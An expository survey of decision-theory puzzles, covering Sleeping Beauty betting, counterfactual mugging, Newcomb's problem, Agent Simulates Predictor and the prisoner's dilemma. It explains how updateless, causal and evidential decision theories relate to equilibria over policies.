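Philosophers reached the same two combinations through arguments about bets. Piccione and Rubinstein described a bet that exploits a halfer who treats her choices as separate. In the Sleeping Beauty version, someone offers Beauty a bet at each waking that wins her \$1.10 if the coin landed heads and loses her \$1 if it landed tails. A halfer who considers only the present waking values the bet at 5 cents and accepts. But on tails she wakes twice and loses \$2, so her policy loses 45 cents on average. If she follows EDT, she reasons that accepting now means accepting at both wakings, values that at minus 45 cents and declines. Rachael Briggs showed in 2010 that in a certain class of cases, halfers who follow EDT and thirders who follow CDT both act on the policy that is best ex ante, and Oesterheld started from that result.

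A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructed one for a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem and argued that it works against evidential decision theorists whether they are halfers or thirders. His argument requires that an agent's action can be evidence of what she would do in situations where her information is different but symmetric.

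For example, if a coin lands heads, Beauty wakes once, in a room that is equally likely to be white or black. If it lands tails, she wakes twice, once in a white room and once in a black room, and the second time she doesn't remember the first. At every waking, a bookmaker offers her a bet that wins \$1 on tails and loses \$3 on heads.

Suppose that she wakes in a white room. This was certain to happen at some point on tails but had only an even chance on heads, so she now thinks tails 2/3 likely. No colour can occur twice in one course of events, so Oesterheld's rule and SIA agree about this. She also sees that a black room would present her with the same problem with the colours exchanged, and concludes that if she accepts here, she accepts there too. She therefore values accepting at

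$$\tfrac23\cdot2-\tfrac13\cdot3=\tfrac13,$$

and takes the bet. Before the coin toss, the policy of accepting in both rooms was worth $\tfrac12\cdot2-\tfrac12\cdot3=-\tfrac12$. The bookmaker can make her loss certain by also offering a bet beforehand that wins her \$2.60 on heads and loses her \$2.40 on tails. She accepts this as well, since it is favourable at even odds. She then loses 40 cents on heads, where she wins \$2.60 and loses \$3, and also 40 cents on tails, where she loses \$2.40 and wins \$2.

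In Oesterheld's theorem, the agent treats her responses to other observations as fixed. If Beauty did so here, accepting in the white room would be worth $\tfrac23\cdot1-\tfrac13\cdot3=-\tfrac13$, and she would decline. Declining in both rooms is the only EDT equilibrium. Oesterheld acknowledged, citing Conitzer, that his result fails once the agent also accounts for correlations between different observations. He suggested that an agent should identify with everything that is perfectly correlated with it. Beauty would then ignore the colour of the room, give tails a probability of one half and decline.

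Beauty could also avoid the loss by not linking her two responses, but then she couldn't escape a bad equilibrium like the one in the coin problem. A UDT agent links the responses and declines, because accepting in both rooms is worth minus 50 cents under the prior, which it uses to value them.

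## Counterfactual mugging and other problems with a predictor

In the problems so far, a policy affects the result only through the actions the agent actually takes. A predictor can also respond to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arises. With such a predictor, whether the optimal policy is still an equilibrium depends on how the predictor works and on whether a player still cares about outcomes that its observation has ruled out.

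### Paying Omega

In Nesov's thought experiment *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega tosses a fair coin, tells you that it landed tails, and asks you for $100. Omega adds that on heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega predicts perfectly, never lies and will never deal with you again. You learn of the arrangement only after the toss, so you had no chance to commit to paying beforehand.

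Let $q$ be the probability that you pay when asked. Suppose that on heads Omega pays with the same probability, as it would if it predicted you by sampling your choice once. The policy then has an ex ante expected utility of

$$U(q)=\tfrac12\cdot10{,}000\,q-\tfrac12\cdot100\,q=4950\,q,$$

so the optimal policy is always to pay. But once you know that the coin landed tails, paying seems to bring you nothing. LessWrong's *Counterfactual mugging*, a reference article on the problem, reports that CDT and EDT both recommend refusing and that UDT recommends paying. EDT refuses because an agent that has updated on tails no longer gives any weight to the branch in which Omega's prediction matters.

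### When Omega runs a copy

Omega might make its prediction by running an exact simulation of you and asking it for $100. You can't tell whether you are the simulation, so your observation, "Omega says tails and asks for $100", now occurs on heads as well:

| Situation | Frequency | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tails: Omega asks the real agent** | 1/2 | −100 | 0 |
| **Heads: Omega asks the simulation** | 1/2 | 10,000 | 0 |

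Under SIA, each situation has a probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of 4,950 and refusing has 0, even for a CDT agent that considers only the present occasion. Paying is the only CDT equilibrium. It is also the only EDT equilibrium, since the observation never occurs twice in one course of events.

In this model, being asked for $100 is no evidence about how the coin landed. The real Omega never lies, but in the simulation you hear "tails" when the coin has landed heads, so you should not be certain that it landed tails.

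If Omega ran the simulation before every toss, you would instead think it two thirds likely that you were the simulation. But the simulation's answer would matter only half the time. This offsets its higher probability, so the case for paying would be just as strong. The theorem in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* covers all such versions.

Simulations can also create bad equilibria. Suppose Omega asks for \$101 on tails, and on heads runs two simulations and pays \$100 only if both pay. Paying with probability $q$ is worth $\tfrac12(100q^2-101q)$, which is −0.50 if you always pay and 0 if you always refuse. But if you expect to pay whenever Omega asks, either simulation would lose the whole \$100 by refusing. The two simulations contribute $2\cdot\tfrac12\cdot100=100$ in favour of paying, while the real agent's loss contributes only 50.50 against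 it. Always paying is therefore a CDT equilibrium (but not an EDT equilibrium), even though every player would do better if they all refused.

### When no copy exists

Now suppose Omega predicts you without simulating you, for example from a general theory of how people like you behave. Your observation then occurs only if the coin lands tails. If you treat the prediction as fixed, refusing leaves you $100 better off the one time you choose, so the only CDT equilibrium is to refuse. Always paying still has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin toss. Taylor's theorem does not apply, because her proof assumes that a change of policy affects the outcome only through occasions when the agent acts.

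Paying is still an equilibrium if the player is identified with the observation. If the player who observes "Omega asks for $100" switches to refusing, Omega predicts this on heads, and ex ante expected utility falls from 4,950 to 0. This result requires the player to keep the ex ante utility function. A player that updates on tails and cares only about its own branch will refuse, even though its response still determines the prediction.

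| What the player considers | Omega runs a copy | No copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| **One occasion, with SIA beliefs** | pays | refuses |
| **Every response to the observation, with ex ante utility** | pays | pays |
| **Every response to the observation, after updating** | pays | refuses |

Dai had modelled the problem without specifying how Omega predicts. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the world program calls the agent if the coin lands one way and a separate prediction function if it lands the other. The agent examines this function to estimate how much its own output affects the prediction. If Omega is right with probability $r$ whatever the agent does, paying has an expected value of $\tfrac12(10{,}000r-100)$ and refusing has an expected value of $\tfrac12\cdot10{,}000(1-r)$. The agent should therefore pay if $r$ is above 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

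*UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* does not list counterfactual mugging among the problems that Slepnev's claim covers. Under his later rule, a player sticks to the best equilibrium no matter how its beliefs change, so it would pay in counterfactual mugging.

A symmetric version shows why the players must not update. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and then gives the agent $10,000 if it would have paid on the other side. No copy exists. In each cell, the first number is what the agent receives if the coin lands heads, and the second is what it receives on tails:

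| | Pays on tails | Refuses on tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays on heads** | 9,900 / 9,900 | −100 / 10,000 |
| **Refuses on heads** | 10,000 / −100 | 0 / 0 |

The ex ante expected utility is the average of the two numbers. If both players have this average as their utility function, paying gains 4,950 whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to pay. If each player instead updates and treats the other's response as fixed, refusing gains 100 whatever the other does. Both then refuse and get nothing, although if both had paid, the agent would have received $9,900 for certain. Updating therefore puts the players in a prisoner's dilemma, even though they are versions of one person.

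### Newcomb's problem and beliefs about being a prediction

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted one-boxing, and left it empty otherwise. CDT recommends two-boxing because the contents are fixed and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. The ex ante optimal policy is to one-box.

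An agent that thinks it equally likely to be real or a simulation run by the predictor reaches a different answer with CDT. If it is simulated, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, which is worth \$1,000,000. If it is real, one-boxing costs \$1,000. On average, one-boxing is better by

$$\tfrac12\cdot1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\cdot1000=499{,}500.$$

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this argument extends. They suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate the agent. If behaviour alone determines what counts as a copy, a prediction that always matches the agent's action may qualify. Such an agent supposes on each occasion that it controls either its action or the prediction, unlike an agent that thinks its choice settles both together.

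The same method works for a predictor that is right 75% of the time. One-boxing is worth $750,000 ex ante and two-boxing $251,000. The agent can imagine that the predictor tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs a simulation on tails. The three possible situations (the real agent on heads, the real agent on tails, and the simulation) are equally frequent, so SIA gives each a probability of one third. One-boxing is better by a third of $1,000,000 minus two thirds of $1,000, or about $332,667.

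Other kinds of dependence are harder to model. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora face a prisoner's dilemma in which Theodora decides twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates on both occasions. Dorothea cares only about herself. She believes that if she cooperates with probability $p$, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

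$$F(p)=\tfrac16+2p^2-\tfrac43p^3.$$

This is how Theodora would behave if, on each occasion, she simulated Dorothea three times and did what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would then be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea thinks she is simulated with probability 6/7. Her ex ante expected utility is $2(1-p)+3F(p)^2$, which peaks at about 2.19 near $p=0.88$. This policy is a CDT equilibrium, but there are two others. One is always defecting, which yields about 2.08, and the other is cooperating with probability 0.36, which yields about 1.68, the lowest of any policy.

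A finite number of simulations can reproduce a dependence only if the dependence is a polynomial with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's actions. In a second version, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time, and Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability $\sqrt{0.8p+0.1}$. This square root is not a polynomial, so no finite number of simulations can reproduce it. But if a dependence is continuous, increasingly many simulations can approximate it, and the optimal policies of the approximate problems approach those of the original.

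Cooper and colleagues also propose a rule for self-locating beliefs that needs no simulations. The rule applies when the dependence is differentiable. Let $F_j(\pi)$ be the policy that some part $j$ of the environment follows when the agent's policy is $\pi$. If the agent moves slightly towards another policy $\pi'$, the response can be written as

$$F_j(\pi+\varepsilon(\pi'-\pi))=F_j(\pi)+\varepsilon\rho_j\Bigl(\sum_a\pi'(a)\,\tau_j(a)-F_j(\pi)\Bigr)+o(\varepsilon).$$

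Here $\tau_j(a)$ is the policy towards which $j$ moves as the agent moves towards action $a$, $\rho_j$ is how fast $j$ moves, and $o(\varepsilon)$ stands for terms that become negligible. The agent weights each situation by $\rho_j$ times the number of times it expects that situation to occur. It also supposes that if it is $j$ and chooses $a$, $j$ acts according to $\tau_j(a)$. SIA is the special case in which every $j$ is an exact copy.

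Under these beliefs, a policy is a CDT equilibrium exactly when no small move towards any action raises ex ante expected utility, so every optimal policy is a CDT equilibrium. In the second version of Dorothea's problem, always cooperating is optimal. If she follows that policy, she can give probability one third to being herself, where cooperating loses her 1.6, and two thirds to being Theodora on one of the two occasions, where it gains her 1.2. On average, cooperating is better by about 0.27.

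The rule also makes a CDT agent pay in counterfactual mugging when no copy exists. Suppose Omega is right with probability $r$. The agent can think it equally likely that it is itself on tails or Omega's prediction on heads, and can suppose that, if it is the prediction, its choice to pay raises the chance that Omega pays by $2r-1$. Paying then has an advantage of $\tfrac12\cdot10{,}000(2r-1)-50$, which is positive when $r$ is above 0.505, as before. This reasoning requires the agent to doubt whether the coin landed tails even after Omega has truthfully told it so.

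### Where modified beliefs fail

No plausible rule for self-locating beliefs works for every predictor. In Cooper and colleagues' counterexample, a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink it with any positive probability. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The optimal policy is never to drink. An agent with this policy knows that the wine is good, so if it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking. If it is the prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent will not drink. So the agent prefers to drink if it gives any positive probability to being real and none to situations that never occur under its policy. The problem arises because the predictor's response is discontinuous at zero, where even the smallest increase in the probability of drinking poisons the wine.

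In another counterexample, an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. The predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation does not take, or in a random box if the simulation takes neither. If the agent and the simulation can randomise independently, the best policy is to take each box half the time, for an average gain of 50 cents. If their random choices always agree, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects its simulation to take neither would gain 50 cents on average by taking a box, so the optimal policy is not a CDT equilibrium.

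Cooper and colleagues define ex ante utility evidentially, as expected utility conditional on the agent having a given policy. This can differ from the value of committing to that policy in advance. For example, if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA, no commitment made after birth can change the prediction, so CDT recommends two-boxing even when the agent chooses a plan beforehand. Whether a policy is ex ante optimal therefore depends on which meaning of "ex ante" is used.

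### Why judge a policy by the prior?

In the charity vote, both "yea" and "nay" were equilibria, and "yea" looked better to a decider who had updated. A commenter on Taylor's post asked why anyone should prefer the equilibrium that is best ex ante to one that looks better after the observation, and suggested that this is essentially the question posed by counterfactual mugging. It would be circular to answer that the ex ante best equilibrium has higher ex ante utility, so the commenter looked for other reasons.

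A UDT agent is reflectively stable, meaning that it has no motive to rewrite itself or hide evidence from itself. An updating agent that knew of Omega's offer before the toss would pay up to $4,950 to commit itself to paying Omega. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* compares such conflicts between earlier and later preferences to those of people who discount the future so steeply at short delays that their preferences reverse as a reward approaches. The comparison is imperfect, because those people change their minds only because time has passed, while the agent facing Omega has learned how the coin landed.

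Stability also tells us only what kind of agent one should want to become. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one reader argued that anyone who wants to be the sort of person who pays must pay when asked. Another answered that the coin had already landed, so the 50% chance of $10,000 no longer existed. Nesov had excluded commitments from the problem in order to separate these two positions.

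A second reason to pay is equal concern for all possible worlds. If the worlds in which the coin landed heads are as real as this one, it seems narrow to care only about this one. The commenter mentioned modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist, and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Nesov had anticipated the appeal to many-worlds by stipulating that the coin gives the same result in nearly every quantum branch. Almost nobody then receives the $10,000, and the prior probability of one half reflects only your ignorance of the result. Someone who pays in that case must care about possibilities that never happened anywhere, or have another reason to pay.

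The commenter also thought the ex ante view was simpler, since it gives every world its prior weight and needs no theory of where in the world one is. It also works better for agents that cannot randomise. A driver who can only always continue or always leave has no CDT equilibrium, but can still rank the two policies while at the bar.

More familiar cases seem to favour paying, but they add ordinary reasons to pay. One reader of Nesov's post imagined that a friend spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets for a $10,000 prize, picks the losing one, and asks you for the money. Several people would repay him, but one pointed out that you have a friendship to maintain. In a 2007 forerunner of the problem, recounted in the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god every day and must decide whether to give to the beggar.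 According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky argued that most people would pay if Omega regularly made such offers. But when such choices repeat, even a selfish agent that updates can pay now to earn more later, so these cases do not settle what to do when Omega comes only once.

The ex ante view also depends on a choice of prior. A reader invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Suppose you open a box, and No-mega emerges with probability $p$. Otherwise Omega emerges and tosses its coin. A policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4950(1-p)$, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10{,}000p$, so you should pay only if $p$ is below about 0.33. A UDT agent applies this test even after Omega has appeared. UDT's supporters reply that Omega's appearance gives no reason to think No-mega equally likely to be watching, but they still have to say which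 possibilities the prior includes and how likely each is.

### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, denies that an act is rational just because it is good to be disposed to do it. He was reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, in which an agent considers what would follow if the theory itself recommended each action. Like UDT, this theory can recommend an act that is bad for the agent in its present situation.

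Suppose that paying a blackmailer $1 will save you from ruin, and that you will never face such a choice again. The blackmailer is very good at predicting people and seldom approaches those who would refuse, so under functional decision theory you should refuse. Schwarz thinks this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be. He says the same of the theory's advice to take only one box in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, since if you can see a million dollars in one and a thousand in the other, you get more by taking both. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

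He also disputes that agents who follow functional decision theory do better. Once two people face the same blackmailer, the one who pays does better than the one who refuses, unless we also count how often each of them meets a blackmailer. An engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count how often that happens, but the best design then depends on the environment. If somebody punished followers of functional decision theory by offering them worse options, the engineer should build a different kind of agent.

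In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed the same theory. If the theory recommended not having children, he might never have existed, so it recommends having them. In following it, he chooses as if his choice settled his father's too. In game terms, the theory treats father and son as one player even though their interests differ, and none of the common-interest results justifies doing that.

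Schwarz would rather change what agents care about. A proud person who prefers ruin to giving in can follow CDT and still refuse blackmail, and so will seldom face it. For counterfactual mugging, it would be enough to make the agent value honouring such bargains at more than $100. Schwarz grants that his preferred agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but thinks such situations practically never arise.

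Schwarz's objection does not refute Slepnev's theorem, because the theorem takes the players' utility function as given. If the player that sees tails evaluates the whole policy using the prior probabilities, paying is its best response. Schwarz asks why a person who has seen tails should value anything that way, and the theorem can't be used to answer that.

### Agent Simulates Predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent is the stronger reasoner. The predictor knows the agent's decision theory and roughly how much computing power it has, but does not simulate it in detail. The agent can fully simulate the predictor, so it works out whether the opaque box is full before it chooses. It then treats the contents as fixed and takes both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more either way. The predictor can foresee this and leaves the box empty. A less powerful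 agent that could not compute the prediction might have won the million.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015) compares two formal versions. In both, a UDT agent looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and acts on the first proof it finds. In one version, the agent uses the axioms of set theory (ZFC), while the predictor uses the weaker axioms of Peano arithmetic. ZFC proves that Peano arithmetic is sound, so the agent can prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor proves that it does. It can therefore prove that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and it one-boxes.

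The other version swaps the axioms. The predictor searches proofs in ZFC up to a certain length, and the agent uses Peano arithmetic but can search long enough to compute the predictor's answer. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000, and if it is empty, the agent proves that taking both yields $1,000. The agent takes both in either case, and the predictor proves this and leaves the box empty. A commenter thought two-boxing might be right here, because the agent's axioms do not prove that the predictor's are consistent. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves that one-boxing yields $0 but does not prove that it yields $1,000,000.

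Problems of this kind undermine an assumption behind the equilibrium reading. The proof of Slepnev's claim assumes a function $U$ that assigns an expected utility to every combination of policies. Suppose a predictor runs the agent for a million steps and leaves the box empty if the agent has not finished. An agent that one-boxes after a thousand steps gets \$1,000,000, while an agent that one-boxes after two million steps gets nothing, even though they have the same policy. The payoff depends on more than the policy, so there is no game over policies in which to look for an equilibrium.

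If the strategies were programs, each would again have a well-defined payoff. UDT2, another version of UDT described in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, represents policies as programs and lets the agent decide how long to think about which is best. But the agent that compares these programs is itself a program, and the predictor may respond to the comparison. If the agent thinks long enough to choose well, it may learn the prediction and no longer have a reason to one-box.

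### Deciding before thinking too much

Thinking longer is a kind of updating. Suppose Omega replaces its coin with a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even. An agent that has worked out the digit assigns probability 1 to one answer and sees no benefit in paying for the sake of the other. A UDT agent that updates on no observations can still refuse to pay if it computes the digit before choosing a policy. Logical updatelessness means choosing a policy without relying on such conclusions, even those the agent can prove. In Drescher's problem, the agent would have to choose its policy as if it did not know what the predictor had computed.

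Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, proposed to do this by choosing a policy early. His agent uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. If the agent has time for $n$ steps, it first runs the inductor for a much smaller number $f(n)$, such as $\log n$, and uses these early beliefs to pick the policy with the highest expected utility. The policy is a program that takes the inductor's later, better beliefs as input and returns an action, so the agent still uses what it learns later, but only in the way it chose beforehand. The agent also occasionally picks a policy at random, so that it can correct wrong beliefs about policies it would otherwise never try.

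As $n$ grows, such an agent comes to pay in counterfactual mugging with a mathematical coin if the coin is too hard to compute in $f(n)$ steps. It also one-boxes in Drescher's problem if $f(n)$ is small enough for the predictor to simulate the choice of policy. The predictor then responds to that choice, so the agent gains by choosing a policy that predictably one-boxes. If the predictor fills the box whenever it assigns one-boxing a probability of at least 95%, the agent can one-box just over 95% of the time and collect nearly \$50 more on average than by always one-boxing.

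Demski called his method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on choosing $f$. If $f$ grows quickly, the agent may learn how the coin landed before it picks a policy. If it grows slowly, the agent's early beliefs may be too poor to pick a sensible policy, and logical induction guarantees almost nothing about beliefs after a short run. The agent also can't change its policy later, and nothing guarantees that the policy will make good use of later thought.

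The method fails on some problems however slowly $f$ grows. In Troll Bridge, the agent gets 5 for not crossing a bridge and 10 for crossing it safely. If the agent crosses while choosing at random, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. Demski sketched a proof that the agent will eventually convince itself that crossing always leads to 0, and will then cross only at random. He had not checked the sketch in detail, and Paul Christiano, another researcher, doubted the argument.

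Years later, Martín Soto argued in the comments that no general rule could tell an agent when to stop thinking and choose. The agent would need to know which information to use and which to ignore, and it could know this only if it had already thought about that information or had started with a lucky prior. In his follow-up, Demski still favoured ignoring observations when choosing a policy, but he no longer thought it made sense to ignore logical conclusions. He was uneasy about treating the two so differently.

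Early selection gives the agent something like the missing function over policies, because its beliefs after $f(n)$ steps assign an expected utility to each policy. But stopping at a different point can change those expected utilities, and so create a different game with a different best policy. Demski thought some stopping points fit our intuitions better than others, but that none gives the uniquely correct version of the problem.

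## The prisoner's dilemma: players with different aims

Slepnev's claim covers only games whose players have the same utility function, so he left out the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* illustrates the game with a swap. Bill's cap is blue and Rose's is red, and each would rather have the other's. Both would rather have two caps than one, and either cap than none. Each must choose between giving their cap to the other, which is to cooperate, and keeping it, which is to defect. Suppose that two caps are worth 5, the preferred cap 3, the original cap 1 and no cap 0. In each cell, Bill's payoff comes first:

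| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Bill defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If she defects, he gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore dominant, meaning it is better for him whatever she does. The same is true for her, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines the game by the condition $T>R>P>S$, where $T$ is the payoff for defecting alone, $R$ for cooperating together, $P$ for defecting together and $S$ for cooperating alone.

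Two identical UDT agents would cooperate. They run the same program on the same input, so their actions match, and each compares 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection. A comment on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* makes this precise for an agent that searches for proofs. For each action, the agent looks for the highest utility it can prove that action guarantees, then takes the action with the highest guarantee. Against itself, it can prove that cooperating yields 3, so it gets at least 3. But in a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only its own action. A copy that defected alone would get 5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium between these agents, even though both would cooperate.

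Slepnev found it "a bit worrying" to exclude even the perfectly symmetric dilemma, but thought it might be better left to a theory of bargaining than treated as a borderline case of choice without conflict. He also came to see the omission as a sign that he had drawn the boundary in the right place. Players in the prisoner's dilemma gain by cheating, unlike players in a common-interest game, so each needs detailed proofs about how the other will behave in order to cooperate safely.

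### What a shared utility function changes

Suppose that an agent is about to become one of two copies, is equally likely to be either, and decides in advance what each copy will do. It values each outcome at the average of the two payoffs:

| | Copy 2 cooperates | Copy 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 cooperates** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Copy 1 defects** | 2.5 | 1 |

If the copies keep this utility function, they play a common-interest game. A copy that defects alone lowers the average from 3 to 2.5, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. It is also the only one, because a copy whose partner defects can raise the average from 1 to 2.5 by cooperating.

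The copies must still care about the average when they choose, even if they don't know which copy they are. A selfish copy would still know that, whichever copy it is, it would get 5 instead of 3 by defecting alone. This is why mutual cooperation was not an equilibrium for the prisoners in Dai's 2002 example, who had forgotten which prisoner they were.

With other payoffs, even copies that care about the average may not always cooperate. If a lone defector gets 7 instead of 5, a lone defection is worth 3.5 on average, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. If both copies cooperate with probability $p$, the average payoff is

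$$3p^2+7p(1-p)+(1-p)^2=1+5p-3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p=5/6$, where it is about 3.08. As Taylor's theorem implies, this policy is an equilibrium, because cooperating and defecting are equally good against a copy that cooperates with probability $5/6$. Two other equilibria are worth 3.5. In each, one copy cooperates and the other defects, so the copies need some way to tell themselves apart, such as the numbers in Dai's two rooms.

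In general, a lone defection has an average value of $(T+S)/2$. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium between copies that value the average exactly when

$$2R\ge T+S.$$

The same condition determines whether always cooperating is the best policy for copies that must act alike. Mutual defection is a second equilibrium if $2P\ge T+S$. For example, if a lone cooperator loses 4 instead of getting nothing, the average payoff from a lone defection falls from 2.5 to 0.5. A copy that expects the other to defect then does best by defecting too, and the averaged game is a stag hunt.

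The players also need to share a prior, because the proof of Slepnev's claim compares ex ante expected utilities. Suppose five of the ten people in the charity vote start out believing that the organiser's coin lands tails 90% of the time, while the rest think it fair. Before learning anything else, the first five value "yea" at 910 and the others at 550, while all ten value "nay" at 700. If each person follows the policy that looks best by their own prior and the coin lands tails, the deciders are certain to disagree and the charity gets nothing. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* accepts a common prior for the versions of a single agent but finds no good reason to assume one for separate agents. People's beliefs are similar in practice because they have long dealt with the same world, and agents that set aside what they have learned lose that source of agreement.

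### Groups that can secure their best outcome

Slepnev's proposed extension applies to games in which some subset of the players can jointly enforce the highest expected utility for each member. The members' utility functions can differ, as long as they can all get their best outcome at once. Two hunters who each want the largest possible meal for themselves can do this by hunting the stag together, so Slepnev thought his extension covered the stag hunt. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma, because the players cannot both get their highest payoff of 5, and neither can force the other to cooperate.

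Game theorists have a related concept, strong Nash equilibrium. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines this as a Nash equilibrium in which no group of players could make some of its members better off and none worse off by changing their strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium, because its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection and both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

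An outcome that gives every player their highest utility is a strong equilibrium, because no group can gain by deviating. But a strong equilibrium doesn't have to give every player their highest utility. Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, and one gets 2 from a concert and 1 from a film, while the other gets 1 from the concert and 2 from the film. They get nothing if they go to different places. Going to the concert together and going to the film together are both strong equilibria, but neither gives both friends their highest utility. Slepnev's extension does not apply to this game, since neither friend alone can enforce a payoff of 2.

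Slepnev's condition and strong equilibrium also treat outsiders differently. Under Slepnev's condition, a group can enforce its outcome whatever the others do. The test for a strong equilibrium keeps the others' strategies fixed, but it applies to every possible group. If two teammates can secure their best result while two strangers elsewhere in the game face a prisoner's dilemma, the team meets Slepnev's condition but the whole game has no strong equilibrium.

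Many games meet neither condition. In an example from *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma*, three pirates each propose a division of ten gold coins. If at least two proposals match, the pirates adopt that division, and otherwise they throw the treasure overboard. Whatever the pirates propose, some pair could do better by agreeing to take the third pirate's share, so there is no strong equilibrium. No pair can guarantee each of its members ten coins either.

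### Two UDT agents with different aims

A UDT agent often has an advantage against an opponent that updates. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other. Each gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If the opponent can predict the UDT agent's policy and treats it as fixed, the UDT agent can gain by adopting a policy of always going straight, because the opponent's best reply is to swerve. This gives the UDT agent the advantage of moving first, even if both drivers act at the same moment.

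Two UDT agents cannot both move first. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski compares them to people who try to coordinate by writing down their decisions at the same time without looking at each other's. Other kinds of agents may also have to guess what the other will do, but they can use experience to improve their guesses, while a UDT agent chooses its policy without using that experience. It wants to settle its policy early enough that the other agent has to respond to it, but it also wants to know how the other will respond. Demski describes the result as a race to make the least informed decision. He adds that choosing whole policies makes the agents' problem harder, because a policy is more complicated than a single action and they have less time to think about it.

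*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts a number game that Slepnev devised in 2011, which shows what they might race for. Two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number. Otherwise both receive nothing. Every pair of numbers that adds up to 10 is an equilibrium. In the original version, a human plays against a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human. If the human writes 9, the agent foresees this and does best by writing 1, so the better predictor gets less, as in Agent Simulates Predictor. If two agents both decide early to write 9, neither gets anything.

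One commenter concluded that there is no best way to play games with several agents. If a game has several equilibria and the players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on who the other players are. Another replied that this should also cast doubt on Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the players somehow know which equilibrium they are in.

Agents might learn this from repeated play. But as Demski points out, repetition creates new equilibria. According to the folk theorems, players who meet repeatedly can sustain many outcomes by punishing anyone who departs from them. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome, but others are very bad for everyone. The players then face a problem more like the stag hunt, which has a good equilibrium that players may not reach.

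### Threats and subgame perfection

When agents choose whole policies at once, they also lose a standard way of ruling out equilibria. The economist Robin Hanson challenged UDT's supporters with a game in which player A first decides whether to cheat player B, and B then decides whether to punish A at some cost to itself. Suppose that cheating gains A 2 and costs B 2, and that punishment costs A 4 and B 1:

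| | B would punish cheating | B would not punish |
|---|---|---|
| **A cheats** | −2, −3 | 2, −2 |
| **A does not cheat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This game has two equilibria without randomisation. In one, A does not cheat because B would punish cheating. In the other, A cheats and B does nothing. B's threat would not be worth carrying out, like Alice's threat to beat Bob up if he stole from her, so game theorists usually accept only the second equilibrium. Only that one is subgame perfect, meaning that its strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including points the players never reach.

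Dai replied that if B follows UDT and A can predict B, then B can reason that a policy of punishing will deter A. But he saw that A could reason the same way and decide to cheat no matter what it predicts about B, expecting B to foresee this and realise that punishment would achieve nothing. If both carry out their plans, A cheats, B punishes, and they get the worst total in the table. Dai acknowledged that subgame perfection no longer seemed reasonable under UDT, and that it was unclear what could replace it to narrow down the equilibria.

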